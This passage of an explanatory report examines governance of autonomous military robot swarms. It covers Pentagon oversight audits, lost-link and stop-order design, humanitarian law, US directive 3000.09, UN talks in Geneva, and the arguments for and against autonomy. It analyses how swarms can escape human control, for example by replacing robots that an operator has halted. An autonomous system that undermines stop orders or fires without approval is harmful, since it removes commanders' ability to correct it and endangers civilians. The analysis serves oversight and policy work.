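The US government recently checked whether the Pentagon does this. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, examined how the department follows its own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, including verification and monitoring, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026.

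GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and six had identified risks in using the system in operations.

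The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because a team that has found risks has at least searched for them. The four teams that had found none may be the greater worry. For a system that learns, the answer about monitoring is the most troubling, because without monitoring nobody would notice if an update made the system worse.

The survey is limited because the officials were describing their own projects, some of which were at an early stage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's caution that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the department was told to speed up in a January 2026 strategy. It covered AI in general, including target recognition, so it can't show how carefully anyone tests ground swarms.

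The division that is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. In a speech that January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He may be right about some office software, but a swarm that carries weapons needs more help working out what to test than three people can give while supporting hundreds of projects.

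An earlier GAO report had criticised the department's testing policies more directly. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policies did not fully match good practice in product development, which involves testers early, tests repeatedly and collects users' opinions throughout. Soldiers could provide much of this testing and feedback. Military Times reports that Rowland and Hester, the retired soldiers who want brigades to use far more robots, also want brigades to train with large numbers of them at their home bases and find the failures there.

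### When the link is lost

A robot first has to detect that it has lost contact. Usually the control station sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the robot treats the link as lost after it misses several signals in a row. Suppose the station sends one signal per second and a fifth of them fail at random. A robot that waits for three misses will wrongly declare the link lost about every two and a half minutes. One that waits for ten will do so about once in 140 days, but in those ten seconds a robot driving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres. In practice, missed signals come in clusters, such as when a robot is behind a building, so false alarms would be more common than this.

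Then the robot needs a rule for what to do next, which people have to write beforehand.

| Rule | Where it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Open ground where people can collect the robot | It blocks a road or doorway, and it may stay out of contact because it can't move to a place with better radio |
| Return | A short, known route back | The route may have changed, and soldiers along it may not expect the robot |
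| Finish the current task, then stop | A brief, harmless task such as mapping one room | Nobody can correct it, and the task may no longer be wanted |
| Continue with old orders | A long mission in which everyone expects gaps in contact | The orders become more outdated with every step |

Stopping is often the cautious choice for a robot near people, but a search robot that stops on the only staircase could trap the people it was sent to find. A rule that is safe for one robot can also be bad for the group. If ten robots lose contact at the same moment and each returns by the shortest route, they may all meet at the same door.

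Designers can combine the rules. A mapping robot might finish its room, drive back to the last place where it had contact, wait there for ten minutes and then return to base. Designers can also apply different rules to different functions. It may be reasonable for a robot to drive home on old orders but not to use force on them, because people may have moved since the operator approved it. An approval that expires when the link fails is therefore much safer than one that lasts until the robot has carried it out. But it also means that an armed robot can't use its weapon while out of contact, so armies that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to let approvals outlast the link.

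The rule must also specify which link matters. Five robots behind a hill may be in contact with one another while none can reach the operator. If the software counts contact with any neighbour as being connected, all five will keep operating as though the operator were still in control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli listed as an open question how long, and in what circumstances, people should trust a swarm they can't interrupt.

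### Getting a stop order to every robot

Making sure that every robot has stopped is much harder than sending the stop order. An operator can send the order to one lead robot, to several group leaders or to every robot directly. If robots pass the order from neighbour to neighbour, it can reach robots that the operator's radio can't, but it can be lost at any step.

If an order must make four hops to reach the last of four robots in a line, and each hop succeeds 90% of the time, the order arrives 66% of the time. If every sender transmits it three times, that rises to 99.6%. A stop order is very short, so repeating it takes little airtime. A separate radio also helps, although a hill might block both radios. The drones in the outdoor collision tests used one radio network among themselves and a second, long-range radio only for contact with the ground, so traffic between drones could not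 crowd out a message from the operator.

Confirmation has to travel back the same way. With one attempt in each direction, the operator hears from the fourth robot only 43% of the time. When no confirmation comes, there is still a 40% chance that the robot received the order. The display should therefore list each robot as stopped, moving or unknown, and the system should keep requesting confirmation from the unknown ones. The confirmation should also report what the robot is doing, such as "speed zero, brakes on", because a robot can receive an order and still roll down a slope.

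A group that has lost contact can't receive an order to stop. The best-supported solution in principle is to make permission to operate expire. Each robot may continue only while its latest permission is less than, say, 60 seconds old, and the operator's station renews it automatically. To stop the group, the operator sends a stop order and ends the renewals. Robots that receive the order stop at once, and the others stop within a minute, as long as their clocks and brakes work. But any loss of contact longer than a minute also halts the mission. Robots that meet only every 20 minutes to exchange data would need permission lasting at least that long, and nobody could stop them during that time.

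A swarm's ability to recover from losses can work against a stop order. Suppose an operator halts two robots near a school because children have come outside. The other robots receive no bids or reports from these two, treat them as lost and, as designed, send replacements to the school. The order therefore has to cover the place or the task as well as the robots, and the rest of the group must be able to tell a halted robot from a broken one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that operators generally tend to have less influence over a swarm the more it can manage without them.

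Late messages can also undo a stop. If an old order to search the next building arrives a minute after the stop order, the robot must not start again. Timestamps solve this problem, as they do for late bids in an auction, provided that only a new human order can restart the robot. A stop order must also reach anything the robot has already released. At Grafenwoehr one vehicle launched 18 drones, and stopping the vehicle after the launch would not have stopped the drones unless they also received the order.

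Recalling robots takes longer than stopping them, and people may have to fetch those that can't drive. Until it is recovered, a halted robot with a weapon or a full battery is a hazard to anyone who finds it, so the operator needs its last position and a way to make it safe. The whole procedure needs its own trials, including some with part of the group out of contact. If every robot stopped within a minute in 300 independent drills, the operator could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of such drills would fail with that software version on that kind of ground.

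## What do law and policy require of the people in command?

A commander who can stop a group of robots may have a legal duty to do so under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main rules on attacks. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the targeting rules as customary law. The treaty doesn't mention robots, but according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), existing humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already applies to autonomous weapons, and states are arguing about whether to add special rules.

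The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, an attacker has to treat a person as a civilian, and a house or school as a civilian building. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio, so the commander has to judge this from the information available at the time.

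The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

### One hour in a district

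Suppose a commander sends ten unarmed robots into a district for an hour to watch and report. The residents have left, and an enemy ammunition lorry is parked in a yard beside an empty school. The commander authorises a crewed unit outside the district to strike the lorry at any time during the hour, but conditions change after 20 minutes.

| Change after 20 minutes | Main rule | What the commander has to do |
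|---|---|---|
| Families take shelter in the school | Proportionality | Weigh the expected harm again, and cancel or suspend the strike if it would be excessive |
| The lorry leaves and a baker's van parks in its place | Distinction | Cancel the strike |
| The robots lose contact, so nobody knows what is in the yard | Precautions | Verify the target again by any feasible means before anyone fires |

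Sending in the scouts is not itself an attack, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. The commander still has to take constant care to spare civilians, and this duty covers how the robots drive as well as what they report.

The duty to cancel depends on somebody noticing the change, but the phrase "becomes apparent" does not specify who. A robot might film families entering the school while its software reports only vehicles, so no person knows the families are there. A commander who chose a system that doesn't report civilians to anyone could hardly use that as a defence, because the duty to verify comes first. Jamming is a better excuse, though a weak one if everybody expected it. In this example, the approval still has 40 minutes to run when the families arrive. The Protocol sets no limit in minutes, but if the approval had lapsed after ten minutes, the unit would have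 had to ask again.

Lawyers disagree about whether a mission in which armed robots select their own targets is one attack or several. If it is one attack, the commander could judge proportionality once, at the start, for everything the group might do during the mission. If every engagement is a separate attack, somebody has to judge proportionality each time. The second reading fits the treaty better, because the treaty prohibits bombarding several separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

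Software could count the people near the school, but a person has to enter how much the lorry matters to the commander's plan. The lorry's importance can also change. If the enemy gun it was supplying is destroyed after 15 minutes, the strike brings less advantage, and harm that was acceptable before may now be excessive.

### Does an update make a new weapon?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, or a new way of fighting, would break international law in some or all circumstances. But each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review of a swarm was thorough.

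The article doesn't define "new". A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts weapons as new if an army modifies them after they have passed a review. For robots that receive new software every week, the need for another legal review should depend on what the software changes. Making the robots drive more slowly on wet clay probably wouldn't require a review, but adding motorcycles to the vehicles they report as military probably would. An update that lets robots adopt one another's labels also needs a review, even though each robot's detector stays the same, because one robot's mistake could then spread through the group.

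A US directive, discussed below, sets a more specific test. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those previously approved, so that it falls outside the approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and small updates can add up. Suppose reviewers approved a detector that mislabels 2% of civilian vehicles, and each weekly update adds a quarter of a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after eight weeks the rate has doubled to 4%. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the version they approved, rather than with last week's.

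Commanders could approve a tested range of speeds for wet ground in advance, but it would make little sense for them to pre-approve whatever targets the robots might learn to recognise.

### What must a commander have known?

Commanders who knowingly order an unlawful attack are responsible for that order, whether soldiers or machines carry it out. Command responsibility is a separate basis for liability that covers subordinates' crimes. Under the Protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and if they failed to take all feasible measures against it.

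The statute of the International Criminal Court holds military commanders to a stricter standard. They are liable if they knew or should have known, so a commander who avoided finding out has less of an excuse. The United Kingdom and Ukraine belong to the court, while the United States, China and Russia do not. In 2001 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a narrower view of the law that applied there, holding that the warning information must have been available to the superior, even if the superior had not read it. An unread test report in a commander's inbox could therefore count as a warning, but not a fault that nobody had recorded.

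These rules fit a robot's mistakes poorly. A robot is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and it can't commit a war crime, because such crimes generally require intent. If software mislabels a family's truck as a military target and everyone relies on the label in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, although the state may still owe compensation.

Command responsibility does cover the conduct of the people who work with the robots. If an operator approves every report within two seconds, including ones that lead to strikes on obvious civilians, a commander who sees this in the records and does nothing has failed to act on information about a subordinate's conduct. A commander may also be personally responsible for sending out a detector unchanged, knowing that it labelled delivery vans as military the week before.

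In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes a statement in the draft UN text that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The statement doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among the commander, the operator and the engineers.

### US policy and "human judgment"

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They do not have to approve every shot, and can also exercise judgement earlier by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears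 in the policy. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The controls must show the system's status clearly, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In the district, the time limit alone would not help, because 40 minutes of the hour remain. The commander would also need to have set the absence of civilians as a limit.

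The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons more closely than semi-autonomous ones. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Three senior officials generally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it doesn't need this review. The Fort Knox vehicles appear to be semi-autonomous. The 18 drones at Grafenwoehr would be semi-autonomous if a soldier selected the target group, and autonomous if the drones found it themselves.

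Just Security illustrates how unclear this boundary is with an example in which a brigade launches a swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether command responsibility would extend to the commander who approved the original target if the swarm's attacks were then unlawful. Under a cautious reading, the approval would end once the formation no longer exists, because the commander never assessed what was around each tank in its new position.

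These rules mostly don't apply to scouts, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If a group of unarmed robots labels targets and a crewed gun fires at them, the policy covers at most the gun. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, which would bring that software under the directive.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian account of a Washington Post investigation, reports that no new version had appeared by the end of September. The 2023 text is still the latest published version.

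In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and the new text suggests where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the quoted passage comes from a chapter on the future. But the directive would not prevent that practice from changing.

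Congress may make some of these requirements law. This year's defence bill includes provisions on human judgment and responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A related bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require that people be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. A statute would be harder to set aside than the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which are in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the recent congressional audit of those tenets, told KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction".

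### China, Russia and the United Kingdom

China supports a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In its 2018 position paper to the UN talks, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with such features unacceptable but accepted highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, a swarm that learns would be exempt as long as it had a working stop command. Few armies would want a weapon without one, so the ban would restrict China very little.

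In a 2022 paper, Russia argued that existing law is sufficient and opposed a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It accepted that people must keep control over these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It did not regard direct control as the only option and counted limits on targets, time and area among the possible methods.

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence, in its policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Setting the system's limits beforehand can count as that involvement, so a British commander, like an American one, would not necessarily have to approve each engagement. In practice, the policy is close to the American standard.

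### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had a mandate to draw up elements of a possible agreement.

The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal. It also calls on states not to make or acquire such weapons if they can't be used lawfully, apart from the few needed for training and countermeasures. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026), the number of states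 that support negotiating based on this draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026.

The final text is weaker in several places. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), another account of the Washington Post investigation, American and Russian delegates secured the removal of requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably". The final text also lost a provision on ethics and a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike. RTVI's account adds that the changes took about 15 hours behind closed doors on the last day, with amendments coming too fast for small delegations to follow. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* shows that participants had already complained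 at the start of the year that terms on predictability and reliability were missing, so the drafters must have put them back before September.

Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to United Nations transcripts, Greece accepted the new version but preferred the old one. Turkey then stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128. The consensus is less impressive because some of these states have said that the central phrase doesn't oblige them to do anything new.

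The next decision came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Over 100 states wanted a treaty. Russia obstructed tougher terms and the United States didn't support binding rules, according to the Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

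The General Assembly, where states vote, has gone further. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The previous year's resolution had 156 states in favour and asked only for the experts to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). These resolutions aren't binding, but they show how isolated the opponents are and make it more plausible that supporters will eventually negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could stop them.

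### What the proposed rules would mean for a swarm

The UN texts and the ICRC's proposals have no separate rules for swarms, but provisions in both would affect them. The ICRC proposed its rules in 2021 and developed them in a working paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's rules would be legally binding, while the status of the UN text is still undecided.

| Issue | UN expert group | Red Cross committee |
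|---|---|---|
| Groups of weapons | The 2025 definition covers a system with "one or more weapons" | Limits on the scale of use |
| Area and duration | A 2023 report says states should limit both when necessary | Limits on both |
| Systems that learn | A draft from the last session let only a human change targets and mission parameters | A ban on weapons whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or explain |
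| People as targets | A ban on attacking civilians | A ban on designing or using autonomous weapons to target anyone directly, including soldiers |

The UN definition leaves open whether ten robots that share targets count as one system or ten. This affects any limit on scale, because a limit on each robot doesn't limit the group as a whole.

The provision on changing targets would matter most for robots that learn. Under it, a swarm could adjust its speed on mud but could not add motorcycles to its own list of targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep this provision and one on the ability to deactivate a weapon. Neither is among the deletions that the Post reported. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would go further, because it could also exclude a swarm with a fixed list of targets if nobody could foresee its group behaviour.

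The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A house that fighters are using is a military target only because of that use, and it can stop being one when they leave. A robot with an hour-old description of the house could not reliably detect that they had left.

The 2021 proposals would also limit autonomous weapons to places without civilians. If the commander in the earlier example had sent autonomous weapons into the district, they would have had to stop once the families returned, even if a strike would still have been proportionate. The rule is easier to apply than a proportionality judgement because the commander needs to know only whether civilians are present. But it would also rule out autonomous weapons in most towns, which helps explain why armies preparing to fight in towns resist it.

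## How much autonomy should such swarms have?

Most proposals for governing armed robots amount to one of four positions. They differ on who should decide to use force, when that person should decide, and whether machines should be barred from attacking some targets.

### Four positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Whether a soldier may shoot someone can depend on whether that person is surrendering, wounded or carrying a rifle only to guard sheep, and a sensor can't measure intent. They also think it is wrong in itself to let software choose which people to kill. The ban would still allow remote-controlled guns, because a person picks the target.

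A less restrictive position is that a person must approve each engagement, because approval is the last chance for someone to notice, for example, that families have moved into a school. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, wants operators to reason about each target and look for evidence against it. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) draws on his warning about operators who work on "mental autopilot". The Pentagon describes human approval as its current practice. NDTV reports that a Pentagon official said the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". Military Times reports that an anti-drone turret needed a person's authorisation in a recent test at Fort Bragg.

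Others would let robots engage by themselves within limits of place, time and target type. The ICRC wants such limits as well as its proposed ban, and it worked with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on what this kind of control would require in practice (SIPRI, 2020). A commander with an hour and a map can think harder about an attack than an operator with 30 seconds and a cropped picture. But the limits reflect a commander's intentions only if the commander writes them. Verbruggen contrasts two American missile systems in this respect. Commanders write new rules for the Navy's Aegis before each mission, and a person must insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot crews instead choose from modes that the designers programmed.

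The United States and Russia come closest to leaving the choice to commanders under existing law, although the Pentagon's directive adds some limits. The best argument for this position is that the law already protects civilians, commanders answer for breaking it, and a rule written for today's robots might prohibit future robots that would spare more lives.

The table shows what a robot could do under each position without asking anyone first.

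| Position | An incoming drone | An unoccupied tank | A soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Fire | Fire | Hold fire until a person chooses the target |
| Approval each time | Hold fire until a person approves | Hold fire until a person approves | Hold fire until a person approves |
| Autonomy within limits | Fire inside the limits | Fire inside the limits | Fire, if the limits include people |
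| Commander's choice | Whatever the commander lawfully allows | Whatever the commander lawfully allows | Whatever the commander lawfully allows |

### Arguments for more autonomy

The argument from jamming has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An enemy can jam the link between a robot and its operator.
2. A robot that needs approval can't fire while the link is down.
3. An army can't rely on a weapon that its enemy can switch off.
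4. So the robot should be able to fire without approval.

Jamming is a problem, and swarms without a central leader resist it best. Verbruggen and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, add that people have less control over such swarms.

But while the link is down, a robot mostly needs to move, whether to clear the road, finish its map or reach a place with a better radio signal. The Ukrainian supply robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering shows that some of this is already possible. Firing is different because jamming also blocks the up-to-date information that a decision to fire depends on. As the outage goes on, the case for letting the robot drive itself gets stronger, while the case for letting it fire gets weaker. Firing at a drone that is diving at the robot is an exception, since the robot needs little outside information to recognise the danger.

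A robot that holds fire when it loses contact will miss some lawful targets, and an enemy who knows this will jam more. How much that matters depends on how often armed robots lose contact just when they have a target, and no army has published a figure. Before they stop requiring human approval to fire, armies can protect the link with relay aircraft, or with fibre-optic cable like that on some drones in Ukraine.

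The Pentagon's argument for letting robots decide for themselves is that future fights will move faster than people can decide, enemies will automate, and whoever waits for approval will lose. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that these pressures "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone.

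Some fights are too fast for an operator to check each report. Warships, for example, carry automatic guns because a missile can arrive within seconds. But a robot wolf at its top speed of 15 kilometres an hour covers only 125 metres in the 30 seconds that an operator might take to check a report. A close-range ambush is the hardest case because a robot that waits may not survive, though the army then loses a machine rather than a soldier. Verbruggen points out that swarms need time to settle after each command and may therefore be unsuitable for time-critical decisions.

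**Too few operators** becomes a stronger reason for autonomy as the force grows. If every robot needs a soldier and an army has more robots than soldiers to spare, the robots must act alone. Scharre argued in an article republished by CNAS (2015) that as a swarm grows, control must shift from individual robots to the swarm as a whole. The shortage of operators justifies autonomous driving much better than autonomous firing, because driving needs constant attention, while approving a shot takes perhaps half a minute now and then.

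If each robot sends six reports an hour and each report takes 30 seconds to check, as in the earlier example, one person who spends half their time checking could cover ten robots. Four vehicles, as at Fort Knox, would need 12 minutes of checking an hour. The 28 robots that Ukraine sent at Russian lines would need 84 minutes, which is enough work for three people. Approval therefore looks possible for the numbers of ground robots that armies have fielded together so far. Checking reports from 1,000 robots would take about 100 people, which is a lot, but far fewer than 1,000 drivers.

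These rates are illustrative, and a sudden burst of reports would be harder to handle. If the 18 drones launched at Grafenwoehr each found a separate target at the same moment, one person would need nine minutes to check them all. The numbers are also likely to grow. According to Military Times, the US Army announced a new command in October 2026 that will prioritize fielding autonomous fires and reconnaissance, among other things, by fiscal 2028. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that month. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are already working to deadlines for it.

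**Protecting soldiers** may be the most persuasive reason to use robots at all. Armies owe their soldiers protection, and robots can do some of the most dangerous jobs. Ryan reports that President Zelenskyy calls replacing soldiers with ground robots wherever possible "highly promising". But a remote-controlled robot already takes the soldier out of the vehicle, so autonomy adds protection mainly where operators have to stay near the front to stay connected to the robot. There, autonomous driving would probably help them more than autonomous firing.

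The most ambitious argument for autonomy is that robots might use force **more accurately** than soldiers do. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers. Soldiers sometimes break the law out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has no emotions and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has better information. Arkin argued that if engineers can build the law's limits into its software, it might obey the law better than soldiers do, and armies should then use it to save civilians. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

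Sharkey replied that no definition of a civilian is precise enough to program, and that sensors can't recognise intent. Arkin accepted that existing robots weren't good enough and supported a moratorium until they were. The survey is good evidence that soldiers have faults, but not that robots would have fewer. Arkin's best point is that a robot can wait before firing because it isn't in danger, but a remote operator several kilometres away isn't in danger either and can wait just as long.

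The right comparison is therefore between software alone and a person using the same software. Verbruggen mentions a proposal to certify only systems that have proved better than people at complex, safety-critical tasks. Such a requirement would test Arkin's claim, but no army has published such a comparison for ground robots.

### Arguments for less autonomy

Several arguments for less autonomy depend on the assumption that people can't control a swarm well. Verbruggen gives the technical reasons. An operator can't command the swarm directly and often has to influence its members or their surroundings and hope the intended group behaviour follows. Preset plays are easier to use, but they reflect the designers' intentions more than the operator's.

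Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In DARPA's OFFSET exercise in 2021, one commander directed about 90 physical vehicles with preset plays. But a central dispatcher assigned those vehicles, and Verbruggen worries most about swarms without one. No army has publicly shown such a ground swarm, so her warnings apply more to swarms that armies may build next than to those they use now.

The objection based on **human dignity** would apply even if robots never made mistakes. On this view, killing someone is acceptable only if another person recognises the victim as human and weighs the reasons. Software only matches a pattern, so it wrongs the people it kills, even those a soldier could lawfully have shot. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised this concern with the Human Rights Council in 2013.

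Defenders of autonomy reply that an artillery crew shelling a map square doesn't recognise anyone either. They also ask how many extra deaths dignity is worth if robots prove more accurate. The comparison with artillery is fair, although someone still decided to shell that place at that time. Better data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values. But the dignity argument is no reason to stop a robot from firing at an empty tank. It also sets a high standard for approval, since an operator who clears a report in two seconds has barely recognised anyone.

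**The responsibility gap** comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon that learns from experience bombs soldiers who are surrendering:

- Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, and they couldn't foresee everything it would learn.
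- The commander who sent it did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

If nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, Sparrow concludes, using the weapon is wrong.

A common reply is that commanders answer for the decision to use a weapon, as they do for a shell that might land short. Sparrow thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair the more the machine chooses for itself. Today's robots seem much closer to the shell than to the machine he imagined, especially if engineers freeze their software during a mission. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on how well a commander can predict the robots' behavior. Learning in the field would widen it. A swarm can also widen it when one robot's wrong label, another's late message and an engineer's update together cause a death that none of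 them would have caused alone.

Verbruggen worries about almost the opposite problem. She thinks people must always be accountable for what autonomous systems do, but doubts it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the swarm. An army would reduce both problems if it named in advance who answers for the software, the limits and each approval.

**Shared mistakes** are a danger when many robots run the same software. Suppose 100 people each check a different civilian vehicle, and each independently has a 1% chance of calling it military. On average one of them is wrong, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is less than one in ten million. If 100 identical robots see similar vehicles in the same light, there might instead be a 1% chance that all of them are wrong together. The average is still one mistake, but the robots could make all 100 before anyone can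 react.

Defenders of autonomy can rightly reply that engineers can correct a known fault in every robot with one update, while soldiers may repeat one another's mistakes for years. Until somebody finds the fault, operator approval and limits on numbers can contain the damage, provided that the operators don't overlook the same things as the software.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American weapons analyst, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. His definition includes ground robots that work together, move by themselves and choose their own targets. The number of deaths grows with the number of drones, so a big enough swarm could pass any threshold for mass casualties. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction* he adds that such swarms can't effectively distinguish civilians from military targets.

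Enough rifles would also be a weapon of mass destruction by the first of these tests. But a massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot, while a few people could release a swarm. That makes Kallenborn's case strongest against swarms that can attack without human approval. The term "weapon of mass destruction" is also vague. The National Interest reports that US government bodies alone use at least 20 definitions. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, published by War on the Rocks, acknowledges critics who say that before the Iraq war the term made supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Elsewhere Kallenborn concedes that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons. Ground robots are still far from comparable, since Russian drones stopped an attack by 28 of them.

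**Escalation** could happen if opposing swarms react to each other faster than people can step in, turning a small incident into a fight nobody ordered. Suppose two unarmed patrols on a border both follow the rule "send one more robot than the other side has". If one side starts with two robots, one side will have 12 after ten responses, although no commander ordered a build-up. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* notes the same concern about interacting swarms. Verbruggen adds that an opponent probably can't tell whether a swarm is armed or only scouting, and may treat an accidental border crossing as an attack.

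People also misread each other, and a government may find it easier to accept the loss of a robot than the death of a patrol. There is no public record of two ground swarms meeting, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger. A rule against robots firing without approval would prevent the worst outcome, but it wouldn't stop the build-up in the example.

**Easier resort to force** is a possible drawback of protecting soldiers. Leaders hesitate to start wars because their soldiers will die, so they may fight more often if robots reduce those deaths. But the same reasoning would count against armour and long-range missiles, and a country defending itself against invasion has good reason to want its soldiers safer. Remote-controlled robots also keep soldiers out of danger, so rules on autonomy would only partly address the problem. Autonomy matters more if it lets a government fight with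 far fewer people, because fewer families would then have a direct stake in the decision to go to war.

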